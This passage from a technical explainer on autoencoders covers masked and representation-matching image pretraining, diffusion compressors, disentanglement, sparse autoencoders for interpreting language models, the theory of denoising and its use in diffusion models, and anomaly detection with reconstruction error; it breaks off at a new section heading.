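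These calculations are exact only for linear networks, and otherwise describe the start of training. Two of He and colleagues' experiments with a deep network support them, though the effects are small. When the masked autoencoder had to predict only the largest principal components of each patch, its linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. When they instead rescaled the target patches to equal brightness and contrast, which gives fine detail more weight, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 73.9%.

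### Pixels or representations?

The main alternative is to predict representations instead of pixels. In Meta's DINO family of models, one network receives an altered view of an image and is trained to predict a second network's output for another view. The second network's weights are a running average of the first's. In the related JEPA methods, a network predicts the codes of hidden regions from those of visible ones. Neither approach has to reproduce every fine detail of the image. However, training can collapse, because an encoder that gives every image the same code makes prediction trivial. A decoder prevents this, but representation-matching methods need another safeguard, such as the running average. *LeJEPA* (2025) instead pushes the codes towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

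Such methods have become the usual choice for ready-made image features, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. They built their own model, Pixio, to try to show that learning from pixels can compete. They found that the best features of a 32-layer masked autoencoder came from around its 20th layer, which suggested that the later layers were doing part of the decoder's work, so they deepened the decoder from 8 layers to 32. They removed blocks of 4 × 4 patches so that the network couldn't copy from neighbouring patches, gave it several summary codes for the whole image instead of one, and trained it on two billion web images.

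They compared a mid-sized Pixio with a somewhat larger version of DINOv3, Meta's leading representation-matching model.

| Task | Masked autoencoder (2021) | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor depth, error (lower is better) | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Street depth, error (lower is better) | 2.740 | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| Camera pose from two indoor views, score | 65.6 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Labelling every pixel, overlap score with a linear classifier | 35.2 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

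Pixio also scored higher on robot control, 78.4 against 75.3. It did worse in linear probing on ImageNet, though the gap narrowed considerably when Yang and colleagues retrained the last layer. Part of that gap may come from the training data, since ImageNet pictures make up about a tenth of DINOv3's training set. In a smaller experiment, a masked autoencoder trained only on ImageNet classified 77.2% of ImageNet test pictures correctly by finding the training pictures with the most similar codes. The same design trained on the web images classified 59.5% correctly, but had a lower error on indoor depth. So a benchmark score depends partly on how closely the training data resembles the benchmark.

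Pixio may not still match DINOv3 when the largest models are compared. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an overlap score of 55.9 for its largest model on the pixel-labelling test, and the largest Pixio scores 50.2, although the two teams may have run the test differently.

*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) removed such differences by training every method on the same videos, with the same encoder design, for 80,000 updates. Training in the style of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, performed best overall, ahead of pixel reconstruction, code prediction and diffusion. But He and colleagues' longest runs used about six times as many updates, and masked autoencoders are known to improve slowly, so Englert and Dubbelman limit their conclusion to small budgets. For sorting pictures by content with few labels, representation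 matching still looks like the better choice. Reconstruction is competitive on tasks that depend on distances and shapes, if it is trained for long enough.

### Compressors for image generators

Most people who use an autoencoder today probably do so unknowingly, through an image generator. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Doing this on full-size images takes a lot of computation, so developers first train an autoencoder, run the diffusion model on its codes, and decode only the finished result. A common choice is SD-VAE, a variational autoencoder that, according to *SlotDiT* (2026), shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. This reduces a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

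The codes also need a predictable scale, because a diffusion model learns by removing fixed amounts of noise. Noise of size 1 would drown out codes between 0 and 0.01 but hardly affect codes in the thousands. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) therefore uses a small KL penalty, mainly to keep the codes in a suitable range.

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the usual variational autoencoders hold generators back, because their codes are short and come from encoders trained purely to reconstruct. It replaces the encoder with a frozen one from a model such as DINO or a masked autoencoder, and trains only a decoder to turn its codes back into pixels. Diffusion models trained on these codes learned faster and produced better images. That suggests Balestriero and LeCun's objection applies to making pictures as well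 as recognising them. (Some defect detectors also reconstruct features of this kind instead of pixels.)

A representation autoencoder doesn't compress the image. A ViT-Large encoder with patches of 16 × 16 pixels turns a 256 × 256 image into 256 lists of 1,024 numbers, or 262,144 in total, more than the image itself contains. Recent work tries to make this code smaller without losing detail. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes a second version of the method that averages the outputs of several encoder layers, since earlier layers keep more fine detail and later ones more of the content. The pooled version then merges each group of neighbouring patches into one list. Merging them in 2 × 2 groups would leave a quarter as many lists.

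### Can training separate the underlying factors?

A generator or a classifier uses the whole code at once, but people who want to understand or edit the code would like each number to stand for one thing, such as an object's size or position. Researchers call such a code disentangled, and many hoped variational autoencoders would produce one if the KL term were strong enough or took a suitable form.

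Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data can't guarantee this without further assumptions. Suppose two independent factors determine each image, with z₁ for size and z₂ for position, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

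These numbers are also independent and have the same distribution as before, but changing the size now changes both of them. A decoder that undoes the mixing before drawing the image produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two descriptions. Baldi and Hornik had found a similar ambiguity in linear autoencoders, whose code units can be mixed without changing any reconstruction. The theorem holds for two or more independent factors with any distribution that has a density, although the mixing function may have to be nonlinear.

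The theorem leaves open whether training might find the right factors anyway, because real data and network designs have structure. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods on seven data sets with known factors, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts for each combination. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The random start accounted for the rest. Neither reconstruction error nor any other measure available without labels reliably identified the good models. Settings that had worked on one data set were also little help on others. When both the data set and the disentanglement score changed, they matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time.

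Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably mean that a classifier needed fewer labelled examples. Few of the models were well disentangled, so this is weak evidence about what a truly disentangled code could do. In practice, the missing information has to come from another source, such as a few labels or the order of video frames.

### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Sparsity is another assumption that might help find meaningful units, and researchers now use it mainly to study language models. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A single activation is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations.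 A sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct the activations might recover those directions, because each token should involve only a few of them.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a widely used set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Each has 24,576 units, 32 times the number of activations per token. The paper credits Anthropic with the first sparse autoencoders for transformer language models. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind released sparse autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 2 models. People label the units by looking at the text that activates them, or have another language model do so.

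The labels are hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether the codes help with a measurable task. They trained probes to detect concepts in a language model, some on sparse codes and some on other inputs such as the raw activations. The probes trained on sparse codes did better on some data sets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone. Sparse autoencoders also seemed good at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

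The result is less surprising given that the code is computed from the activations. It can make a concept easier to find, but it can't add information about the concept that the activations lack. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites two more negative findings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results on practical tasks in 2025 and gave this research lower priority. The AxBench study found that simple methods steered a model's behaviour better.

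Other results are more favorable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that units active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which had been suspected to be a failure of training, represent real features of the language model. *Latent Terms* (2026) extracts sparse units from search engines that represent each text as a list of numbers. It reports that these units can serve as a vocabulary for BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query.

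Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out uses like this. Their main test favours ordinary probes because someone has already chosen the concept and labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder can produce its list of units without a chosen concept or labelled examples, so it may be more useful when people don't yet know what to look for, though its results are also hardest to check in that case.

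## How does a denoising autoencoder remove noise?

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to output the clean original. It can't do this by copying the input, so its code can be any length.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, proposed this as a way to prepare deep networks for classification. Each training step has four parts:

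1. Corrupt: choose a fixed fraction ν of the entries of a clean example x at random and set them to zero. Call the result x̃.
2. Encode: compute the code z = g(x̃) from the corrupted example.
3. Decode: compute the reconstruction x̂ = h(z).
4. Compare: measure the error between x̂ and the clean x, and adjust the weights of both parts to lower it.

The corruption changes each time an example is used, so the network can't memorize one pattern of damage. If the thermometer pair (2, 2) loses its first reading, the input is (0, 2), and a network that copied it would have an error of 2²/2 = 2. To do better, the network has to estimate the missing reading from the other one, so it learns how the entries of its data depend on each other.

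Two years later, in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) also tried corrupting the input with Gaussian noise and with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a random fraction of entries to their lowest or highest possible value. They let the designer give more weight to errors on the damaged entries than on the intact ones. The masked autoencoder of He and colleagues goes further and counts only the errors on missing patches.

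### Denoising as preparation for classification

Removing noise was not the aim of either paper. Vincent and colleagues wanted good starting weights for a classifier, and used denoising to force the network to find useful features. They pretrained the network one layer at a time, as was usual, and each layer learned to remove noise added to the codes that the layer below produced from undamaged examples.

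They compared this with stacks of plain autoencoders, stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The test problems included harder versions of the handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images each. The table gives the percentage of test images each method misclassified.

| Problem | Support vector machine | Plain autoencoders | Boltzmann machines | Denoising autoencoders |
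|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard digits (50,000 training images) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Rotated digits | 11.11 | 10.30 | 10.30 | 9.53 |
| Digits on random pixels | 14.58 | 11.28 | 6.73 | 10.30 |
| Digits on photographs | 22.61 | 23.00 | 16.31 | 16.68 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 55.18 | 51.93 | 47.39 | 43.76 |

Denoising autoencoders had a lower error than plain autoencoders on nine of the benchmark's ten problems, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. The Boltzmann machines were clearly better at digits on random pixels. On the hardest problem, rotated digits on photographs, a three-layer network without pretraining had an error above 89%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

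Adding noise also changes the features an autoencoder learns. Vincent and colleagues trained networks on 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs, using 200 code units for only 144 pixels. The plain autoencoder's weights had no recognisable structure. Weight decay produced at best a few blob detectors across a wide range of strengths, while enough Gaussian noise produced detectors for edges at particular angles. On handwritten digits, masking more pixels produced detectors for larger shapes, such as whole strokes. A network can fill in one missing pixel from its neighbours, but when half the pixels are missing it needs information from further away.

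### The best output is an average

A noisy input usually doesn't determine the clean one. Suppose the network outputs the value r for one pixel, and let m be the average of the clean values that the pixel could have had, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy input. The expected squared error is then

(r − m)² + V

where V is the variance of the possible clean values around m. The network has no influence on V, so the best output is r = m. The same holds for every pixel, so the best reconstruction is the average of all clean images compatible with the noisy one.

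This average can be unlike any of the images that go into it. Suppose the noise hides the exact position of an edge, so that one pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A network that outputs black or white is wrong by a full unit half the time, so its expected squared error is 0.5. Grey (0.5) is never the true value, but its squared error is always 0.25. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) attributes the blur in restored images to the network averaging over plausible pictures whose edges lie in slightly different places. Longer training can't remove this blur, because the blurred average has the lowest expected squared error.

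For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry, Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, write the best output as

r(x̃) = E[p(x̃ − ε)(x̃ − ε)] / E[p(x̃ − ε)]

where p is the density of the clean data and the averages run over random noise ε. Each x̃ − ε is a candidate for the clean input, and its weight is the density of the data there.

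For example, suppose a building keeps half its rooms at 18 degrees and half at 22, and a thermometer reads 19. If its noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, a room at 18 is about 55 times as likely to give this reading as a room at 22, and the best estimate is 18.07. If the standard deviation is 4, the reading hardly distinguishes the two, and the best estimate is 19.75. No room has that temperature. So more noise makes the denoiser average over a wider neighbourhood of the input. (A reading of exactly 20 comes back as 20 in both cases, though no room is at 20, which matters for anomaly detection.)

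### Noise along the data and across it

The thermometer pairs show which part of the noise a denoiser can remove. Suppose the readings, taken as deviations from the average temperature, follow a normal distribution with variance 4 along the diagonal, where both thermometers rise and fall together, and 0.01 across it, where they disagree. Gaussian noise then adds a variance of 0.25 in each direction.

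For data like these, the best denoiser multiplies the deviation in each direction by a constant k. If λ is the variance of the clean data in that direction, the expected squared error is

(1 − k)²λ + k²σ²

The first term is the error from shrinking the true signal, and the second is the noise that remains. Their sum is smallest at k = λ/(λ + σ²). Along the diagonal, k is 4/4.25, so the denoiser keeps 94% of a deviation. Perpendicular to the diagonal, k is 0.01/0.26, so it keeps only 4%.

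The pair (3, 1) has an average of 2, and each reading differs from that average by 1. The denoiser returns about (1.92, 1.84), which has an average of 1.88 and a difference of 0.04 on either side. The bottleneck network in the first example returned (2, 2), removing the disagreement completely. The denoiser removes almost all of it without a bottleneck, and also moves the pair slightly towards the overall average.

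Along the diagonal, the noise variance falls only from 0.25 to 0.235, because a warmer room can produce the same readings as a room where both thermometers happen to read high. Across the diagonal, the remaining error is less than 0.01. In total, the denoiser removes about half the noise.

Denoising works better on images because they have many more directions across the data than along it. For example, 784-pixel images might have a variance of 4 in six directions and 0.01 in the other 778. The same noise then has a total variance of 196, and the best denoiser leaves an error of about 8.9, so it removes more than 95% of the noise. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so very little of it lies along the few directions of the data.

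### The density gradient

The density gradient of the data at a point is the gradient of the log-density there. It points in the direction in which the data become more common fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. (Most papers call it the score.) For Gaussian noise and squared error, the best denoiser satisfies

r(x̃) − x̃ = σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

where p_σ is the density of the noisy data. The change that the denoiser makes to its input is thus the noise variance times the density gradient.

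The formula comes from differentiating the noisy density p_σ(x̃), which is the sum, over all clean points x, of p(x) times the Gaussian density of the noise x̃ − x. Differentiating this Gaussian with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ². Dividing the differentiated sum by p_σ(x̃) gives the gradient of log p_σ(x̃) and turns the sum into an average over clean points, weighted by their probability given x̃. The gradient is therefore (m − x̃)/σ², where m is this weighted average of x, which is also the best denoiser's output.

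In the thermometer example, the noisy data have variance 4.25 along the diagonal, so the gradient of the log density at a deviation of a is −a/4.25. Multiplying this by the noise variance, 0.25, gives −0.059a, so the denoiser removes about 6% of the deviation and keeps 94%, as before.

Vincent showed in 2011 that for certain autoencoders, training to denoise is a form of score matching, a method that fits a model to the gradient of the data's log density. Constant factors in the density don't affect this gradient, so score matching doesn't require checking that the density adds up to 1 over all possible inputs, which would take an impossible amount of computation for images.

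Vincent's result depended on the form of the network. Alain and Bengio proved a version for any network, provided it is flexible enough and has enough data. They considered the density of the clean data, p, and showed that as the noise shrinks towards zero,

r(x) ≈ x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

This approximation can fail badly when the noise is not small compared with the thickness of the data. Along the thermometers' diagonal, it predicts that the denoiser keeps 93.75% of a deviation, close to the true 94%. Across the diagonal, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, five times that of the data. The clean density gradient at a deviation of a is −a/0.01, so the approximation gives an output of a − 25a = −24a, which turns a small disagreement into a huge one with the opposite sign. Such cases are common in practice, since *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and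 colleagues, 2013) reports that large noise, comparable to the range of the input, works best. The formula with the noisy density does not require the noise to be small.

Alain and Bengio also connected denoising to contractive autoencoders. For small noise, the denoising objective is approximately

E[‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖∂r/∂x‖²]

The second term penalises the reconstruction's sensitivity to the input, and the noise variance sets the strength of the penalty. Rifai and colleagues had penalised only the code's sensitivity. For a linear network, the denoising loss equals the reconstruction error plus this penalty at any noise level, as (1 − k)²λ + k²σ² shows for a single direction.

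If output minus input follows the density gradient, the reconstruction error is large where the density changes steeply and small where it is nearly flat. The error therefore does not directly indicate whether the density is high or low, although many researchers had treated it as a stand-in for how improbable an input is.

### Training without clean targets

The four training steps require clean examples, which are sometimes unavailable. A sharp photograph of a dark scene needs a long exposure, and a living cell under a microscope may move before the exposure ends. Lehtinen and colleagues' Noise2Noise method replaces the clean target with a second noisy picture of the same scene.

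Suppose the true value of a pixel is 20 and the noisy targets are 19.5 and 20.5, equally often. The output with the lowest average squared error is still 20. In general, if the target is x + e and the noise e averages zero whatever the input, the expected error is

E[(r − x − e)²] = E[(r − x)²] + E[e²]

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so the same network is best for both kinds of target. The measured training error stays high because no network can predict the noise in the second picture, but the network still improves.

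Lehtinen and colleagues tested this with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They measured quality in decibels (dB), where an increase of 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error. Averaged over three sets of test images, networks trained with noisy targets reached 31.61 dB and those trained with clean targets reached 31.63 dB, a difference within the variation between training runs. BM3D, a widely used method that groups similar patches of an image and filters them together, reached 30.89 dB.

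Noisy targets can work better than clean ones when the number of exposures is limited. With 2,000 exposures in total, averaging many exposures into a clean target for each scene left enough for only 100 scenes. Taking two noisy pictures each of 1,000 scenes instead gave results several tenths of a decibel better.

Noise2Noise needs noise that averages zero and is independent between the two pictures. The noise may be correlated within one picture. When Lehtinen and colleagues blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels had similar errors, training was slower, but the final quality was within 0.1 dB of the earlier result. Overexposure violates the zero-average condition. If a pixel's true value is 250 and the camera caps values at 255, the recorded values average less than 250, and the network learns to make bright areas too dark.

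Changing the error measure can help when the noise doesn't average zero. Random text printed over a picture pulls the average towards the text's mean colour, a medium grey. But if the text covers each pixel less than half the time, the median of the recorded values is still close to the original colour. A network learns to predict the median if it is trained on absolute instead of squared error. When random colours replace most of the pixels, the median fails too, but the original colour may still be the most frequent value. Lehtinen and colleagues used a third error measure to approximate the most frequent value, and it worked even with 90% of the pixels replaced.

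Pairs of pictures are often hard to get. In biomedical imaging, for example, aligning two pictures pixel by pixel is often impractical or costly (*Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration*, 2025). In *Noise2Void*, Krull, Buchholz and Jug (2018) avoid the need for pairs by using a single noisy picture as both input and target. An ordinary network would just copy the picture, noise included, so they give the network a blind spot that forces it to predict each pixel from its surroundings without seeing the pixel itself. In practice, they pick random pixels in a 64 × 64 patch, replace each with the value of a nearby pixel, and count the error only at those positions.

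This works if the noise averages zero and is independent from pixel to pixel, while nearby pixels in the clean picture are related. A pixel's surroundings then help predict its clean value but not its noise. The method fails on noise with a visible structure. If a faulty sensor adds horizontal stripes, the network can predict a stripe's brightness from the pixels to the left and right, so it reproduces the stripe. The network also removes real details that their surroundings don't predict, such as a star one pixel wide. Krull and colleagues found that the method denoised moderately worse than training on clean targets or pairs of noisy images, but still better than BM3D.

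*Noisier2Noise* (2019) handles structured noise in single pictures but requires a known noise model. It adds a second sample of noise from that model to a noisy picture y to make z, then trains a network to predict y from z. On average, the original and added noise contribute equally to z, so the best prediction of y contains half of z's noise. Doubling the prediction and subtracting z cancels the noise and leaves an estimate of the clean picture. The results were within 0.5 dB of Noise2Noise and better than Noise2Void's.

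### When the test noise differs from the training noise

After training, the thermometer denoiser keeps 94% of a deviation along the diagonal and 4% of a deviation across it, whatever the noise. The next table gives its expected squared error, summed over both directions, for several kinds of test noise.

| Variance of the test noise | Error before denoising | Error after denoising | Error of a denoiser made for this noise |
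|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.25 in each direction (as in training) | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 in each direction | 2.00 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.5, only along the diagonal | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.5, only across the diagonal | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The direction of the noise matters far more here than its amount. The denoiser slightly damages clean inputs because it shrinks real variation, and when the noise is stronger than expected, it removes somewhat less than it could. But when both thermometers err in the same direction, almost all the noise remains, and even a denoiser made for this noise could remove little of it. An attacker who can choose the direction of a perturbation can therefore pick one that the denoiser barely reduces, whereas random noise takes such a direction only by chance.

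Changing the kind of corruption can produce much larger errors. Suppose a linear network trains only on thermometer pairs in which exactly one reading is missing. It has to turn both (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (2, 2), so it learns to make each output the sum of the two readings. Given the undamaged pair (2, 2), it outputs (4, 4), because it compensates for a missing reading even when none is missing.

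It is harder to predict how nonlinear networks will handle unfamiliar noise. Vincent and colleagues expected a denoiser to take larger steps from points further from the data manifold, so that even distant inputs would end up near it. The exact formula supports this for the best possible denoiser, but a real network is trained only at the points where its corrupted examples land. Bengio and colleagues warn that its estimates may be good for clean points near the corrupted input but poor for distant ones, even though they would be correct everywhere with unlimited data and capacity.

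The usual remedy is to vary the noise during training. Lehtinen and colleagues drew a new standard deviation between 0 and 50 for each example, so their network had to estimate the amount of noise in the picture while removing it. This prepares the network for different amounts of Gaussian noise, but it may not work on stripes, missing pixels or other corruption that was left out of training.

### From denoisers to diffusion models

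A denoiser can also generate new data. Bengio and colleagues proposed corrupting an example, sampling a clean version from the probabilities the network assigns to possible originals, and repeating both steps on the result. They proved that if those probabilities are correct and the corruption is broad enough for the process to reach all of the data, its outputs eventually follow the distribution of the data.

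That loop uses one kind of corruption throughout, which forces a compromise. With little noise, each round changes the image only slightly, so getting from one kind of image to another can take a very long time. With a lot of noise, many different clean images could have produced the input, so the network has to represent a complicated distribution. A diffusion model avoids this compromise by using many noise levels in order, from very high to almost zero. Typically, one network learns to denoise at all of these levels and takes the noise level as an extra input.

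Generation starts from pure noise. In a single step, the best denoiser would return something close to the average training image, because almost any training image could have produced such a noisy input. The method therefore moves the input only part of the way towards the denoiser's output, then runs the denoiser again at a slightly lower noise level. To reduce the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ − Δ, a simple version moves the input a fraction Δ/σ of the way.

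The thermometer data show why this works. With noise of standard deviation 10, the noisy data have variance 104 along the diagonal, so a typical deviation is 10.20. The best denoiser reduces it to 0.39, far less than the 2 that is typical of clean data. Moving only a tenth of the way toward the denoiser's output reduces it to 9.22, which is typical of data with noise of standard deviation 9. Each further step reduces the deviation to what is typical at the next lower noise level. If the steps are small enough, the final data have the same variance as the clean data, 4 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it.

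The same procedure can produce sharp images from a denoiser that outputs blurred ones. The denoiser outputs an average of the clean images compatible with its input, and at high noise this average shows only the broad layout. Once the input has moved towards one layout, fewer clean images are compatible with it, so the next average is sharper. Each step follows the density gradient at that step's noise level, so the model needs the exact formula for noisy data rather than the small-noise approximation.

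Li and He (2025), however, point out in *Back to Basics* that most diffusion networks predict the noise, or a mixture of noise and image, and argue for a return to predicting clean images. Predicting the noise and predicting the image can place very different demands on a network with limited capacity, even though subtracting either prediction from the input gives the other. Clean images lie near a manifold with few dimensions, whereas noise fills the whole space. For the imaginary images with six main directions, a denoiser that outputs the clean image can discard nearly everything in the other 778 directions, but one that outputs the noise has to pass it on almost unchanged.

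Li and He tested this with plain transformers that work directly on pixels, without a separate autoencoder to compress the image first. They split images into patches of 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels. A 32 × 32 colour patch contains 3,072 numbers, which can be more than the network keeps for each patch. Networks that predicted clean images still produced competitive results, whereas those that predicted noise or a noisy mixture could fail catastrophically. A layer too narrow to carry the whole patch, called a bottleneck, can pass on the few directions in which the data vary, but not the noise.

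*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) measured how much of an image these networks use at different noise levels. It tested two of Li and He's trained models, which divide an image into 256 patches, by limiting how many patches they could use to predict a given clean patch. With 32 patches, the larger model's squared error was about 7% higher than with the whole image at noise level 1, and about 22% higher at noise level 4. Vincent and colleagues had seen the same tendency in their digit networks, where heavier corruption produced detectors for larger shapes. Even with the whole image available, the error at level 4 was almost three times that at level 1, as one would expect, because a noisier input is compatible with more clean images.

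## How does reconstruction error become an anomaly detector?

The thermometer network had an error of 0 for the normal pair (2, 2) and 1 for the anomaly (3, 1). Detectors based on autoencoders assume that a network trained on normal data will generally reconstruct anomalies worse than normal inputs, so they use its reconstruction error as an anomaly score. This assumption is plausible because training minimizes the error only on the normal examples it uses. But training doesn't raise the error on other inputs, and some anomalies, such as (1000, 1000), have very low errors.

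### Clean and mixed training data

Sometimes designers can train on data they know to be normal, such as recordings from a healthy machine. Otherwise they train on an unlabelled mixture and hope it contains few anomalies. Papers often call both settings "unsupervised", though *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls training on normal data only "semi-supervised". A mixture is easier to collect, and it may be the only option when nobody knows what the anomalies look like.

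Even rare anomalies can spoil the training, because squared error weights extreme examples heavily. Suppose the thermometer readings have a variance of 4 along the diagonal and almost none across it. In 1% of the pairs, one thermometer reads 5 degrees too high and the other 5 degrees too low, with either equally likely to be the high one. These faults add 0.01 × (5² + 5²) = 0.5 to the variance across the diagonal. A linear autoencoder with one code number keeps the direction of greatest variance. Here that is still the diagonal, so the faulty pairs have an error of about 25 and stand out.

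If the faults are 21 degrees instead of 5, they add 8.82 to the variance across the diagonal, so the network now keeps the difference between the readings and discards their average. Normal and faulty pairs both have an average error of about 2, so the error no longer separates them.

### From an error to an alarm

After training, the designer calculates the reconstruction error on held-out normal items, which the network hasn't seen. Errors on the training items would be too low, because the network has adapted to them. The threshold is usually a percentile of the held-out errors. With 1,000 held-out items and a threshold at the 99th percentile, ten errors lie above it. The detector flags any new item whose error exceeds the threshold. If new normal items resemble the held-out ones, it will flag about 1% of the normal items, but the true rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7% because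 the estimate rests on only ten items.

Setting a threshold this way requires no anomalies, but it doesn't show how many anomalies the detector will catch. The percentile usually depends on how many alarms people or equipment can handle. For example, *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026), a study of a detector for particle collisions, uses the 99.75th percentile, which lets through one in 400 ordinary collisions.

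In *TRACE*, Gadirov, Westra and Frey (2026) chose a threshold by eye. They trained an autoencoder on simulated images of the whirls that form behind an obstacle in a flow, plotted the errors of the test images, and set the threshold at 0.0003 to isolate the few that stood out. Several of these showed irregular turbulence. But they chose the threshold using the same images they applied it to, and they had no labels, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

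For images, the squared error at each pixel also gives a map of where the reconstruction failed. Suppose a scratch covers 20 pixels of a 256 × 256 grey image, and the reconstruction is off by 0.5 at each of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scratch adds only about 0.00008 to the mean squared error, less than the 0.0001 that results if every pixel is off by 0.01. On the map, however, each scratched pixel has 2,500 times the error of a pixel that is off by 0.01. A detector can therefore score an image by the largest value in a slightly smoothed map instead of the average. Autoencoders tend to blur, so the map also shows errors along sharp edges in normal images. If the objects always appear in the same position, dividing each pixel's error by the typical error at that pixel in normal images reduces this problem.

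### AUROC and false alarms

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, this curve plots the share of anomalies the detector flags against the share of normal items it flags. The area equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every anomaly above every normal item gives 1.

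AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose one detector scores half the anomalies above every normal item and can't distinguish the other half from normal items. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A second detector scores every anomaly higher than exactly 75% of the normal items and also has an AUROC of 0.75. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal items, the first detector catches about half the anomalies and the second catches none.

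AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 items, 10 of them defective, and a detector catches 9 of the defects while flagging 1% of normal items. Those rates are good by most standards, but 1% of the 9,990 normal items is about 100 false alarms, so only 9 of 109 flags, or about 8%, are correct. A stricter threshold that flags 0.1% of normal items would cause about 10 false alarms. Even if it caught only 6 defects, 6 of its 16 flags, or 38%, would be correct.

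The share of flags that are correct is called precision, and whether a precision of 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An inspector can check 109 flagged parts in an afternoon, but operating on 100 healthy patients would be a disaster. Many papers therefore also report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against the share of anomalies caught. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC changes with the share of anomalies in the test data, so it is hard to compare between data sets.

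### Reconstruction probability and robust autoencoders

Mean squared error treats a deviation of one unit the same way in every entry of the input, although some entries normally vary far more than others. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, addressed this with a VAE whose decoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each entry. Their detector draws several codes for an input, decodes each one, and averages how probable the original input is under the results. It flags inputs with a low probability. Written as an anomaly score, using the negative log-probability, each entry x contributes

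(x − m)²/(2s²) + ln s

plus a constant. Suppose a machine has a temperature sensor that normally stays within about 0.1 degrees of the prediction and a pressure gauge that typically varies by 5 units. A deviation of 1 degree has a squared error of 1, and a deviation of 10 units has a squared error of 100, so the plain score treats the pressure as far more suspicious. In the formula, the first term is 50 for the temperature and only 2 for the pressure. The weakness is that the network learns s from its training data. For an unfamiliar input, it may output a value of s so large that a serious deviation looks ordinary.

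Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, addressed mixed training data. They split the data X into two parts, X = L + S, where L is the part the autoencoder can reconstruct and S is a remainder in which most entries should be zero. The objective is

‖L − h(g(L))‖ + λ‖S‖₁

where ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. Training alternates between two steps. With S fixed, backpropagation trains the autoencoder on X − S. With the autoencoder fixed, each entry of S becomes the difference between X and the reconstruction, except that the penalty shrinks large differences and sets small ones to zero, as it does with the activations of a sparse autoencoder. A second version of the penalty treats all entries of an example as a group, so that whole examples move into S together.

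The thermometers with 21-degree faults show why this can help. Putting the faults into S adds 42λ to the penalty for each faulty pair, or 0.42λ on average over all pairs. Keeping the faults in L and putting the ordinary temperature variation into S would add about 2.26λ on average if the temperatures are normally distributed. The penalty therefore favours the correct split, whereas squared error favoured the faults. But the alternating steps may not reach the best solution, and λ is hard to choose without labels. If λ is too small, ordinary variation also moves into S, and if it is too large, the faults stay in L.

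### Choosing which particle collisions to keep

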